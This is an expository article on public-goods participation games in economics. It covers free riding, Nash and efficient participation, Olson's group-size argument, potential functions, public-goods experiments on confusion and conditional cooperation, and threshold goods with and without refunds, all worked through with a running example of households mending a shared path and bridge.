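# Public-goods participation games: how contribution costs decide who takes part

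## Public goods, private costs and Nash equilibrium

In a participation game for a public good, each member of a group decides whether to help provide something that all members can use, including those who don't help. Helping has a cost in time, money or effort. Economists and political scientists use these games to study labour unions, lobbying groups, military alliances and neighbourhood works. They call the decision-makers agents, who may be people, households, firms or states. The central question is which agents take part, and how this changes as the cost of taking part rises or falls.

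David Hume described the free-rider problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people, he thought, would hardly manage it, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* traces the formal tools for analysing the problem to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked out the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1950, and to the economist Paul Samuelson, who defined public goods mathematically in 1954. The economist Mancur Olson then built a general theory of groups on the problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

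### A shared path

Suppose two households, Ada's and Ben's, live at the end of an unpaved path. Every winter, rain cuts holes in it and brambles grow across it. One Saturday in spring, each household decides whether to spend the day on repairs, without knowing what the other will do. A day's work by either household improves the path for both. The participation cost, c, is the value of the Saturday to a household that gives it up to take part. The added benefit, b, is how much each household gains from one more participant.

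The path is a public good, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* defines in the standard way as a good that is non-rival and non-excludable. The path is non-rival because Ben's walking on it leaves just as much path for Ada. It is non-excludable because, if Ada mends it, she cannot practicably stop Ben from using it. Neither property is absolute, since a locked gate would turn the path into what economists call a club good, and heavy traffic would leave less room for each walker. Olson's definition relies only on non-excludability, which is the property that tempts people to stay at home. Rivalry matters more when the group grows, because it determines whether newcomers reduce the benefit to everyone else.

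A household's payoff is its benefit minus any cost it bears. Ada's *best response* to a choice by Ben is whichever of her two choices gives her the higher payoff given his. If staying at home is her best response whether or not Ben works, it is her *dominant strategy*, and she can choose it without guessing what Ben will do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices in which each household's choice is a best response to the other's. Neither household can gain by changing its choice alone, but the outcome may still be bad for both.

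A separate test is whether an outcome is *efficient*, which from here on means that total benefit minus total cost is as large as possible. The efficient number is the number of participants that achieves this. Calculating the total requires benefits and costs to share a unit, such as money. Economists also use a weaker comparison that requires no adding up. One outcome is Pareto-superior to another if at least one agent is better off and nobody is worse off.

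### One day's work at three costs

We assume that each participating household gives both households a benefit of 3 and, to begin with, that a Saturday costs 2. Each cell in the tables below lists Ada's payoff first and Ben's second.

| Cost 2 | Ben participates | Ben stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada participates** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Ada stays out** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Ben works, Ada gets 4 by joining in and 3 by staying at home. If Ben stays at home, she gets 1 by working alone and 0 by also staying at home. Participating is therefore the dominant strategy for her and, by symmetry, for him. Both participate, and their total payoff is 8, the highest possible. Each household would mend the path for its own benefit, even though the other gains too.

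| Cost 4 | Ben participates | Ben stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada participates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Ada stays out** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

At a cost of 4, the dominant strategy switches to staying home. Ada does better at home whether Ben works (3 against 2) or not (0 against −1), and the same is true for Ben. Neither participates and both get 0, although both would get 2 if both worked. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Talking it over does not help by itself, because Ada still does better at home if Ben promises to work. The total payoff is a useful test when only one person works. If Ada works alone, any change that helps her makes Ben worse off, so the Pareto comparison gives no reason to prefer another outcome. The total favours having both work, because it rises from 2 to 4 when Ben joins her.

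| Cost 7 | Ben participates | Ben stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada participates** | −1, −1 | −4, 3 |
| **Ada stays out** | 3, −4 | 0, 0 |

When a day is worth 7 to each household, both again stay at home, and this is now the best outcome for them jointly, because a day's work yields only 6 in total, 3 to each household. If both worked, each would receive 6 and lose a day worth 7, ending at −1.

Two borderline costs separate these cases. At a cost of exactly 3, a household is indifferent between working and resting, so all four outcomes are equilibria. At exactly 6, a day's work produces just what it costs, so the total is 0 whether neither household, one or both take part.

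The same ordering of payoffs can arise with an indivisible good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Public Goods* entry, Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and the station costs 150. If both contribute, they split the cost and gain 25 each. If only one buys it, the buyer loses 50 and the other gains 100. Neither buys, although their combined valuations exceed the cost by 50.

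### Any number of agents

Now suppose n households use the path, and each one that participates adds b to every household's benefit. If m others participate, a household gets b(m + 1) − c by participating and bm by staying out. The difference, b − c, doesn't depend on m, so whatever a household expects the others to do, it does best to participate if c is below b and to stay out if c is above b.

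For the group the sum is different. When s agents participate, each of the n agents receives bs, and the participants pay cs between them. Total benefit minus total cost is therefore

nbs − cs = s(nb − c).

This rises with every participant if c is below nb and falls with every participant if c is above nb. The efficient number is n in one case and 0 in the other. Under-contribution is thus the equilibrium exactly when

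b < c < nb.

Everyone participates when the cost is below that band and nobody does when it is above, as should happen in both cases. The band is (n − 1)b wide, which is the benefit a participant gives to all the other agents and ignores when deciding whether to take part.

CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, part of a free economics textbook, has a version of the game in which four farmers share an irrigation project. A contribution costs a farmer $10 and brings every farmer $8. No self-interested farmer contributes, so all end with nothing. If all contributed, each would clear $22 (four times $8, less $10). These farmers face a dilemma whenever a contribution costs between $8 and $32. Laboratory experiments often present the same structure with a common pot: people choose how many tokens to put in, and the experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it out equally.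 The multiplier corresponds to nb/c, the total benefit of a contribution divided by its cost, so the dilemma arises when the multiplier is between 1 and n.

The band applies to agents who weigh only their own payoff. CORE Econ also considers a farmer, Kim, who cares about her neighbour Jim as much as about herself. A contribution by Kim alone is then worth $16 to her, $8 for each of them, so she pays the $10 cost. Repetition can also change the outcome, since a farmer may contribute this year to keep others contributing next year. Both changes affect what the agent counts as its gain, but not the money at stake in a single year.

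Comparing c with nb is a special case of the Samuelson rule. In the textbook chapter *Public Goods*, Hindriks and Myles let two consumers choose how much of a public good to buy and show that in equilibrium they buy too little, since both would be better off if both bought more. The Samuelson rule says that efficiency requires the benefits of one more unit, added up over all consumers, to equal the cost of that unit. In the linear game, each additional participant adds the same total benefit, nb, so it is efficient for everyone to take part if nb is greater than c and for no one to take part if nb is less than c.

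### When staying out wastes something

Nobody clears the path at a cost of 4 or at a cost of 7, so counting participants cannot show whether the households are forgoing a gain or avoiding a loss. Telling the two cases apart requires b, c and n. A rule that forced both households to work would raise each household's payoff from 0 to 2 at a cost of 4, but lower it from 0 to −1 at a cost of 7. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* includes this distinction in the idea of a collective good. Cleaner air counts as a collective good for a group whose members prefer everyone paying for it to nobody paying.

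Whether the work is worthwhile depends on the size of the group. If a day's work costs 7 and each household that uses the path gains 3, the work produces only 6 for two households, so it is a waste. For ten households it produces 30, and it would be wasteful not to do it.

When the cost of a Saturday falls from 7 to 4, the two households behave as before, but they now forgo a gain that did not exist at 7. The total forgone, n(nb − c), grows as c falls towards b. It is greatest just above b, where each household is closest to taking part, and disappears when c drops below b and every household takes part. A modest subsidy therefore has a large effect if it brings c below b, but doesn't change participation if c stays above b.

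In the equilibrium at cost 4, nobody produces the good, so nobody can free ride, although people often call the whole problem free riding. The current Stanford Encyclopedia entry on free riding calls this case the non-production form of the problem. In the other form, some agents provide the good and others enjoy it without helping.

### Olson's claim about large groups

Olson argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act on their shared interest unless someone coerces them or offers each of them a separate reward for joining in. He was disputing a common assumption in the social sciences, that groups with a shared interest tend to act on it much as individuals act on theirs. In his summary, "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests." He gave three reasons: as a group grows, each member's fraction of the group's gain shrinks, it becomes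 less likely that one member or a few together will gain enough to bear the cost for everybody, and the costs of organising rise.

He proposed an empirical hypothesis that the goods large groups want cost more than any single member stands to gain from them. He considered defining a small group as any group that manages to provide itself with a good, but rejected the idea because it would make that part of the theory true by definition.

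In the linear game the claim depends on how b changes as n rises. On Olson's condition, a member will provide the good alone if its fraction of the group's gain exceeds the ratio of the cost to that gain. With identical agents the fraction is 1/n and the ratio is c/(nb), so the n cancels and the condition is that c is less than b. If newcomers take nothing away from the existing users of the path, b stays at 3 and a hundred households behave as two do. Growth discourages participation when the households divide a fixed gain. Suppose a day's work costs 4 and saves 12 in repair bills, which the households split equally. With two households, each saves 6 and both work. With four, each saves 3 and none works, although the work is still worth three times its cost. In Olson's dictionary entry *Collective Action* (2008), a member who acts alone gets a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten identical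 members and a millionth in a group of a million. The larger group lowers the incentive only if the total benefit does not grow in proportion to the membership.

"Less" also needs a definition. *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) distinguishes each member's contribution, which most economists expect to fall in larger groups, from the group's total contribution, which may still rise. Another possible measure is the distance from the efficient number. Inside the band that distance is n, so it grows with the group even though no individual behaves differently. Anyone testing Olson's claim has to specify which of these quantities they are measuring and what they assume about b.

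### What the linear game leaves out

The path example is simple because every day's work adds the same benefit of 3, each household knows the other's cost of working a Saturday, and the households are alike.

For many goods, the benefit of a contribution depends on how much others contribute. The fifth day of clearing brambles may add less than the first, and a footbridge is no use until enough people have helped to finish it. An agent's best response can then depend on how many others take part, so staying out need not be a dominant strategy even where there is a free-rider problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who would leave millions of other taxpayers to fund a national police service, but would join a local patrol if there were no police.

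Agents may also have incomplete *information about costs*. Ada knows what her own Saturday is worth but may not know whether Ben has a bad back or a job that weekend, so she has to decide based on how likely each possibility is. Finally, there can be *differences between agents* in their costs or their endowments, the resources each holds before deciding. Even a small difference changes the kind of equilibrium. If the day costs Ada 2 and Ben 4, Ada mends the path and ends with 1, while Ben free-rides by staying at home and ends with 3.

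## Which pure equilibria exist when each participant adds something

Suppose three more households move in along Ada and Ben's path, so that five now use it, and a day's work no longer adds a fixed amount. The first household to work fills the deepest holes and adds 8 to every household's benefit. A second adds 5, a third 3, a fourth 2 and a fifth only 1, because by then there is little left to repair. All the households work equally well, so the benefit depends only on how many take part. A day's work costs each household the same amount, c.

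### Leaving and joining

Let a(s) be the added benefit of the s-th participant, and let B(s) be the benefit each agent receives when s agents participate. Then B(s) = a(1) + … + a(s), with B(0) = 0.

When s agents participate, one who goes home saves c and loses a(s). An outsider who joins pays c and gains a(s + 1). A pure equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which every agent makes a definite choice, so s participants form one exactly when

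a(s) ≥ c and a(s + 1) ≤ c.

The first inequality means that no participant gains by leaving, and the second means that no outsider gains by joining. Only the second applies when nobody participates, and only the first when everybody does.

Angulo (2026), in *Who Pays for a Connected Public Good?*, proves the same two-part test for a game in which participants are not interchangeable. After an earthquake, local organisations run radio relays that serve everyone, and the active operators split a fixed bill. The value of the service is determined by the largest connected group of relays. Switching off any relay in a ring of eight leaves the other seven connected, but switching off one near the middle of a line of eight leaves a connected group of only four. An operator stays on as long as her share of the bill is no more than the value that would be lost if she left. On the path, by contrast,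 the loss is a(s) whichever household goes home.

### Five households at different costs

At a cost of 4, two households work, because the second adds 5 to its own benefit and a third would add only 3. At a cost of 6, one household works, because the first adds 8 and a second would add only 5. At a cost of 9, no household works, because the first would gain only 8 from its day's work.

Each added benefit counts five times for the group, because all five households receive it. The fifth household's work produces a total benefit of 5, so all five should work if the cost is 4. If the cost is 6 or 9, only four should work, because the fourth household's work produces 10 and the fifth's produces only 5.

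| Cost of a day (c) | Participants in equilibrium | Efficient number |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 to 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 to 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 to 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 to 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 to 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 to 15 | 0 | 3 |
| 15 to 25 | 0 | 2 |
| 25 to 40 | 0 | 1 |
| above 40 | 0 | 0 |

At a cost on the border between two rows, some household is indifferent or the group is, and the numbers in both rows qualify.

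The gap arises because a household compares c with a(s), while its participation raises the group's total whenever 5a(s) exceeds c. Angulo makes the same point about the relays: a participant who withdraws counts only her own loss, although everyone's benefit falls. When added benefits decrease, the equilibrium number can never exceed the efficient one, because if the last participant's added benefit covers the cost, n times that benefit does too. The two numbers are equal only if no participant's added benefit lies between c/n and c. In the five-household example, that happens only when a day costs less than 1 or more than 40.

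The total net benefit in equilibrium is well below the efficient total. At a cost of 4, it is 57 (65 in benefits less 8 in costs) rather than 75. At 6 it is 34 rather than 66, and at 9 it is 0 rather than 54. Every household would be better off at the efficient number of workers, including those who would have to start working. At a cost of 4, the two workers end with 9 each and the three others with 13 each, but if all five worked, each would end with 15.

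As the cost rises, the forgone total falls a little within a row of the table, then jumps each time another household drops out. It is largest when the cost is just above 8, where the last remaining worker drops out.

In the linear game, a subsidy had no effect unless it lowered the cost below the added benefit, in which case everyone joined. With decreasing added benefits, a modest subsidy raises participation slightly. Lowering the cost from 4 to 2.5 brings in only the third household. All five join only if the subsidy lowers the cost below 1.

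The test doesn't settle which households work. At a cost of 4, any two of the five can be the ones who work, so there are ten equilibria, and each household would rather be one of the three at home. Staying home isn't a dominant strategy, because a household that expects fewer than two others to turn out does better by working. Ada can't tell from the payoffs whether she should be one of the two, so the households have a coordination problem as well as a free-rider problem.

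### Why there is always a pure equilibrium

With decreasing added benefits it is easy to find a pure equilibrium by going down the list until the added benefit falls below the cost. For a list that rises and falls irregularly, it is less obvious that any number passes both parts of the test. One always does, provided all agents share the same benefit function. The proof uses a *potential function*, a single number attached to each possible outcome that changes by exactly as much as the payoff of any agent who changes its choice. For this game it is

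P = B(s) − cs,

the benefit that one agent receives, less the costs of all the participants.

Suppose s agents participate and one more joins. Its payoff changes from B(s) to B(s + 1) − c, a change of a(s + 1) − c. The potential P changes by the same amount, from B(s) − cs to B(s + 1) − c(s + 1). If the agent leaves, both changes reverse. Some outcome maximizes P, because n agents with two choices each have only 2ⁿ possible outcomes. At that outcome, no agent can raise P by changing its choice alone, so no agent can raise its own payoff that way, and the outcome is a pure equilibrium.

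The proof holds whether or not added benefits fall, and even if they are zero or negative. It also holds when costs differ, if the sum of the participants' own costs replaces cs in P.

It is tempting to read P as a measure of how well the group is doing, since it is a benefit minus a total cost. It counts the benefit only once, however, while the group receives it n times. P is what a single household would have left if it paid for everybody's work and no one else used the path. At a cost of 4 the two measures are far apart:

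| Participants | Benefit to each household | Potential | Total benefit minus total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 36 |
| 2 | 13 | 5 | 57 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| 4 | 18 | 2 | 74 |
| 5 | 19 | −1 | 75 |

Suppose all five households begin at work and then reconsider one at a time. One goes home because its day of work adds 1 and costs 4, and then a second and a third leave. The potential rises from −1 to 2, then 4, then 5, and stops there with two households still working. Each household that left did better than if it had stayed, given what the others were doing at that moment, but the three departures reduced the group's total from 75 to 57.

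Every such step raises P, so a sequence of self-interested changes can never return to where it began and must end in an equilibrium. *Complexity of equilibria in binary public goods games on undirected graphs* (2023) uses a potential function to prove a similar result for a class of yes-or-no games on networks. If agents keep switching to better choices, they reach a pure equilibrium in a number of steps that grows at most quadratically with the number of agents.

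If agents don't share a benefit function, a pure equilibrium may not exist. Suppose Ada gains 5 from a first participant and 1 from a second, Ben gains 1 and then 5, and a day's work costs each of them 3. Ada wants to work only if Ben stays at home, and Ben wants to work only if Ada does. If neither works, Ada starts. Ben then joins her, Ada goes home, and Ben stops too, which restarts the cycle. None of the four outcomes is therefore a pure equilibrium. On networks, where each agent benefits from what its neighbours do, *Computing Equilibria in Binary Networked Public Goods Games* (2019) reports that even checking whether a pure equilibrium exists is computationally hard when benefit functions differ.

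### What Gradstein and Nitzan proved

In 1990, the economists Mark Gradstein and Shmuel Nitzan analysed the game with decreasing added benefits for agents who know each other's payoffs. They found that pure equilibria are inefficient and the group provides too little of the good, as in the table for the five households. Economists already knew this about the version in which agents choose how much to give, so their result shows that restricting agents to yes or no doesn't remove the problem.

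Their surprising result concerns mixed equilibria, in which at least one agent chooses at random. These are inefficient too, but the group may provide too much on average. Suppose each of two agents faces a cost of 3 to participate, and the first participant adds 10 to each agent's benefit while the second adds 1. One participant is efficient, giving a total payoff of 17 against 16 for two, and in a pure equilibrium exactly one agent participates. But if neither knows which of them should participate, there is also an equilibrium in which each does so with probability 7/9. On average, 1.56 agents then participate and each agent's benefit is 10.1, both more than in the efficient outcome. The average total payoff is still only about 15.6, because sometimes both participate and occasionally neither does.

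Gradstein and Nitzan also listed conditions under which inefficiency again means too little of the good: a large enough group, added benefits that are stable enough from one participant to the next, or a cost that is low or high enough. Underprovision also returns if the efficient benchmark must treat identical agents identically. In the two-agent example, a planner who had to give both agents the same probability would choose 17/18, which is higher than the equilibrium's 7/9. The overprovision therefore comes from a failure to divide the roles, and the free-rider incentive is still present.

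### When each participant adds more than the last

For other goods, each new participant adds more than the one before. One household can do little about a fallen tree, but five can move it. In the reversed list, the first participant adds 1 and the next four add 2, 3, 5 and 8, while the cost stays at 4.

It is now an equilibrium for no household to work, because one that started alone would gain 1 at a contribution cost of 4. It is also an equilibrium for all five to work, because one that stopped would lose 8 and save 4. No number in between is an equilibrium. With one or two households working, those working want to stop. With three, each working household wants to stop and each of the others wants to join, so the outcome depends on who moves first. With four, the fifth wants to join.

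Both equilibria exist at any cost between 1 and 8. Below 1 a household would work even if alone, and above 8 it would not work even if all the others did. Full participation remains efficient up to a cost of 19, so between 8 and 19 the households face an ordinary free-rider problem. Between 1 and 8 they face a coordination problem, since each household will work if it is confident that the others will. Talking could help here because no household has a reason to break an agreement that everyone will work, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma a promise changed nothing.

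The potential function now has a peak at each end. At a cost of 4, it is 0 when nobody works and −1 when everybody does, with lower values in between. The group total is 0 at the higher peak and 75 at the lower one, so higher potential does not imply higher welfare.

Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, give a quick way to sort such games, based on how the sign of an agent's gain from joining changes as the number of other participants rises from zero. With the original list and a cost of 4, the gains are 4, 1, −1, −2 and −3. With the reversed list they are −3, −2, −1, 1 and 4. In the linear game they all have the same sign. Peña and colleagues study large populations in which groups are drawn at random and the choice with the higher payoff becomes more common. If the gains change from negative to positive, full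 participation and no participation are both stable, and the outcome depends on the starting share of participants. With the reversed list, the population moves towards full participation if that share is above about 58 per cent, and towards no participation if it is below.

A formula in Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues (2026), *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*, shows how the costs at the two borders separate. A group splits the proceeds equally, and each contribution produces δ times as much as the one before. With three agents and a δ of 1, the game is linear and has a single border, where a contribution produces three times its cost. If δ is 2, nobody contributing is an equilibrium until the first contribution produces three times its cost, but everybody contributing is an equilibrium once the first contribution produces three-quarters of its cost.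 Between those two values, both are equilibria. If δ is ½, the borders are where the first contribution produces 3 and 12 times its cost. Between them neither extreme is an equilibrium, so some agents contribute and others don't.

### What people do in the linear game

Experimenters have mostly tested the linear case, where the prediction is sharpest. In a typical session of the common-pot game, a few strangers each receive an endowment, say 20 tokens. Players can give any amount, but since every token brings the same return, the argument for a yes-or-no choice applies to each token separately. If each token given returns 0.4 to the giver, a player who cares only about her own money keeps all 20. Repeating the game doesn't change this as long as everyone knows when it will end. Nobody has a reason to give in the last round, so giving in the second-to-last round can't encourage later giving,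 and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, pooled 237 linear games from 129 studies, with 17,940 participants. On average, players gave 49 per cent of their endowment in the first round, and the share then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. The theory's prediction of zero giving is therefore badly wrong for the first round, although giving does move towards zero.

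Results vary with the setting. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, ran the game with 2,591 adults in 134 Honduran villages. Groups of five played ten rounds. Each player had 12 lempiras per round, and the pot doubled, so each lempira contributed returned 0.4 to its giver. A session paid the equivalent of $3.75 to $11.09 in a region where people earn about $2 a day. Average giving started at just over 7 lempiras and ended at about 6, a decline of roughly one percentage point a round. The villagers did not know how many rounds they would play, which weakens the case for predicting that they would give nothing.

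In an online experiment, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025, *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*) varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions and 7,100 participants. Even in the games without punishment, players gave 73 per cent on average. Some of those games allowed players to chat or to reward one another, and in some the endowment began in the pot, so players had to withdraw it to keep it. The average contribution rate therefore depends partly on how the game is designed.

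#### Confusion

One explanation for early giving is that many players don't understand the game, so they give while they are unsure which choice earns them the most and give less as they find out. The best evidence that something like this happens comes from games in which a contributed token returns *more* than 1 to its owner. Theory predicts that everyone in these games gives everything, because both selfish and generous players do better by contributing. In ten such experiments, Burton-Chellew and West found that players began by contributing 66 per cent. This was less than predicted, whereas players in the ordinary game give more than predicted. Confusion or spite could explain the shortfall, but altruism could not.

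Burton-Chellew and West then tested whether the speed of the decline fits learning by trial and error. Let r be what a contributed token returns to its owner and N the size of the group. Per token of endowment, a player's own choice can change her payoff by up to 1 − r, and the others' choices can change it by up to r(N − 1). Her influence is the first amount divided by the sum of both. When her influence is low, her earnings depend mostly on what the others give, so she can hardly learn from them that giving costs her money.

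In a test of how pure learners behave, 216 people put coins into a "black box" for 16 rounds. They did not know that the box was a public goods game or that other people's coins affected what came out. In groups of three with a return of 0.4, where players had 43 per cent influence over their own payoffs, inputs fell from 46 to 15 per cent of the endowment. In groups of twelve, or with a return of 0.8, influence was 12 or 11 per cent, and inputs finished at just over half the endowment. In the 237 ordinary games, contributions also declined faster where players had more influence.

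Learning also fitted the data better than several models of fair-minded or patient cooperators. That is good evidence about how fast contributions decline, but weaker evidence about why people initially give half their money, because learners must begin at some level of giving. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012), an earlier experiment that also restricted what players knew, concluded that simple learning could not reproduce the pattern of decline that economists attribute to conditional cooperation.

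#### Conditional cooperation

On the rival account, most players understand the game and are willing to give if others do. They start out hoping that others will give, but cut back when they meet people who give little. Experimenters look for such players by asking each participant how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which 61.3 per cent of participants give more when others give more, and 19.2 per cent give nothing whatever the others do.

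A confused player might also match the others, perhaps because he thinks his best choice depends on theirs. Replacing the others with computers separates confusion from fairness, because nobody has a reason to be fair to a computer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, after giving participants extra training. People gave significantly more when they played with humans than with computers, and the mix of types also differed. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences drive giving between humans.

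Two groups of critics disputed how much confusion the training had removed. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that in one of the two experiments 74 per cent of participants still failed a basic question about whether the amount that earns a player most in a round depends on what the others contribute. In the linear game it doesn't. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, objected that there was no comparison group with ordinary instructions, and that participants gave substantial amounts even to computers. Both objections seem right, but neither explains why the same trained people gave more to humans than to computers. That difference is a reasonable measure of social motives, while the giving to computers needs some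 other explanation.

Confusion or habit may explain that remainder. *Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies* starts from the observation that most public goods outside the laboratory are not linear. When the benefit added by each contribution varies, helping strangers can be the best choice even for a selfish person, as it is for the first two households on the path at a cost of 4. People may learn a rule of thumb from such cases and apply it to a laboratory game that looks similar, where it loses them money.

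The Honduran sessions show most clearly how conditional cooperation affects a group. After the third round, contributions separated into a low cluster and a high one, and players rarely moved between them. If about 60 per cent of a group's players gave more than the average in the early rounds, the group was very likely to finish with high contributions. Papamichalis and colleagues estimate that when the rest of the group gave one lempira more in one round, a player gave nearly one more in the next. The money payoffs were linear, so if players cared only about money, the only equilibrium of a single round was for nobody to give. But if a player prefers to give when others give, her gain from giving rises with the number of others who do, as on the path with the fallen tree. With such players, nobody giving and everybody giving can both be equilibria, and the first few rounds can determine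 which one a group ends up near.

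## Goods that need a minimum number of participants

The five households' path crosses a stream, and the footbridge over it has rotted. Lifting the new beam takes at least three people. If at least three households come to help on Saturday, the bridge is built and each of the five gains 10. If fewer come, there is no bridge. A fourth or fifth helper doesn't make the bridge any better. Helping takes a day, which costs a household 4 whether or not the bridge is built.

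The bridge is a threshold good, which is provided in full if k or more agents participate and not at all if fewer do. Here n is 5, k is 3, the benefit v is 10 and the participation cost c is 4. In *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) worked out the equilibria of this game for agents who each contribute the same fixed amount or nothing. They compared a rule under which participants lose their contributions if the good isn't provided with one under which they get them back. Malueg (2009) calls the game under the first rule the contribution game and under the second the subscription game. Malueg's examples include fund drives for public radio and neighbourhood security programmes.

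### Three helpers or none

Without refunds, a household's payoff depends on its own choice and on how many of the other four turn out:

| | 0 or 1 others | 2 others | 3 or 4 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participates** | −4 | 6 | 6 |
| **Stays out** | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games*, McBride (2010) labels the three columns "lost cause", "pivotal" and "redundant". A household gains by participating only in the middle column, where exactly k − 1 others take part and its choice decides whether the bridge is built.

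The pure equilibria can be found by checking the possible numbers of participants. If some households participate but fewer than k, each would save c by withdrawing, since the bridge is not built either way. If exactly k participate, each is pivotal. Withdrawing would save c but lose v, so all of them stay as long as c is below v, and no other household wants to contribute because the bridge will be built anyway. If nobody participates and k is at least 2, a household that contributed alone would lose c and the bridge would still not be built, so nobody participating is an equilibrium whatever the cost. When k is 1, a single household can provide the bridge, so nobody participating is an equilibrium only if c is at least v.

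A pure equilibrium never has more than k participants. With four households at the stream, any one of them can leave without stopping the work, so each would rather be at home. The fourth household is not needed as insurance, because in a pure equilibrium each household correctly expects what the others will do. All four have the same reason to leave, though, and if two leave at once, the bridge project fails.

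The test from the game with varying added benefits gives the same answer when the five added benefits are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. There are ten ways to choose three households from five, so the game has ten pure equilibria with a bridge, plus one without. In each equilibrium with a bridge, three households end with 6 and two with 10, for a total of 38, the highest possible. The game also has mixed equilibria for some costs.

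The pure equilibria are the same for any cost between 0 and 10, so a subsidy that cuts the cost of a day from 9 to 1 changes nobody's best response in any of them. Above 10, only the equilibrium with no participants remains, but the bridge is still worth building until the cost of a day reaches about 16.7, where three days' work costs as much as the 50 that the group gains. In general, the group forgoes a worthwhile good in every pure equilibrium when c lies between v and nv/k. In that range, though, the three who did the work would be worse off than with no bridge unless the other two compensated them.

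### Refunds

Now suppose that participants in a failed attempt get their contribution back. McBride points out that this is easier with money than with labour. Palfrey and Rosenthal's example, repeated in Bagnoli and Lipman's *Provision of Public Goods* (1989), is a colleague who collects money for an office coffee club and returns it if there isn't enough. The households might come close to a refund by agreeing to start only if three people are at the stream by nine.

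In the table, the −4 becomes 0. Three participants are still an equilibrium, because the refund changes nothing for a group that succeeds, and zero participants are still an equilibrium too. One participant is now also an equilibrium. That household gets its contribution back, so it gains nothing by withdrawing, and a second household would gain nothing by joining, because two participants are too few and it would only get a refund. Two participants are not an equilibrium, because an outsider could bring the number to three and gain 6. In general, any number of participants up to k − 2 is an equilibrium, and so is k. For the bridge, this adds five equilibria, one for each household that could be the lone participant, which brings the total to sixteen: one with no participants, five with one and ten with three.

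Refunds are meant to encourage contributions, but they add equilibria in which the good is not provided. These new equilibria are weak, meaning that at least one agent could switch without losing anything, and here every agent could. Refunds also weaken the equilibrium with no participants, because contributing alone no longer costs anything. *Reciprocity Networks and the Participation Problem* (Dufwenberg and Patel, 2015) restates the result in terms of strict equilibria, where an agent who switches alone loses. Without refunds, the ten equilibria with a bridge and the one with no participants are all strict, but with refunds only the ten are.

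A small chance of error is enough to upset the weak ones. If everyone plans to stay at home but each household has a 1 per cent chance of turning out by mistake, any one household faces about a 0.06 per cent chance that exactly two of the other four turn out. That is some 150 times the chance that three or four do. With a refund, a household that turns out gains 6 if exactly two others do, loses 4 if three or four do, and is otherwise unaffected, so it should turn out. Without a refund, it would almost certainly lose 4.

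Bagnoli and Lipman used a similar idea to rule out failure when agents can give any amount. In their example, a streetlight costs 1 and each of two neighbours values it at 0.6. Any split that adds up to 1, with neither paying more than 0.6, is an equilibrium. Both giving nothing is also an equilibrium, because neither would pay the whole cost alone. Requiring robustness to mistakes doesn't rule this out, because the most likely mistake could be that one neighbour pays for the whole light, and then the other is right to give nothing. Bagnoli and Lipman therefore also exclude contributions that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Neither neighbour should then offer more than 0.6, so an offer below 0.4 can't get the light built, and the only equilibria left are those in which the contributions add up to 1. Their argument assumes that each neighbour knows what the light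 is worth to the other.

#### Fear and greed

A household may stay at home because it fears that too few others will come and its day will be wasted, or because it hopes that enough will come without it. A refund removes only the first reason. Without a refund, turning out is worthwhile only if the household thinks it has more than a 40 per cent chance of being pivotal. With a refund, the chance of failure no longer matters, and turning out is worthwhile if the household is more than two-thirds as likely to be pivotal as redundant. A pessimist might see an 80 per cent chance that too few others will come, a 15 per cent chance of being pivotal and a 5 per cent chance of being redundant. For this household, turning out has an expected loss of 2.5 without a refund and an expected gain of 0.7 with one. An optimist who expects three others to come still stays at home. If all five households were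 needed, nobody could be redundant, and with a refund turning out would never leave a household worse off than staying at home.

Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, tested the two motives separately. Each of seven people had $5 and decided once whether to contribute all of it or keep it. If enough contributed, everyone received $10, so contributors ended with $10 and the others with $15. If too few did, contributors ended with nothing and the others kept their $5. A "money-back guarantee" returned the $5 to contributors when the attempt failed. A "fair share" rule instead took $5 from non-contributors when it succeeded, leaving everybody with $10. Ledyard (1994), in *Public Goods: A Survey of Experimental Research*, gives the percentages who contributed:

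| Rule | Three of seven needed | Five of seven needed |
|---|---|---|
| No refund | 51% | 64% |
| Money back after failure | 61% | 65% |
| Fair share after success | 86% | 93% |

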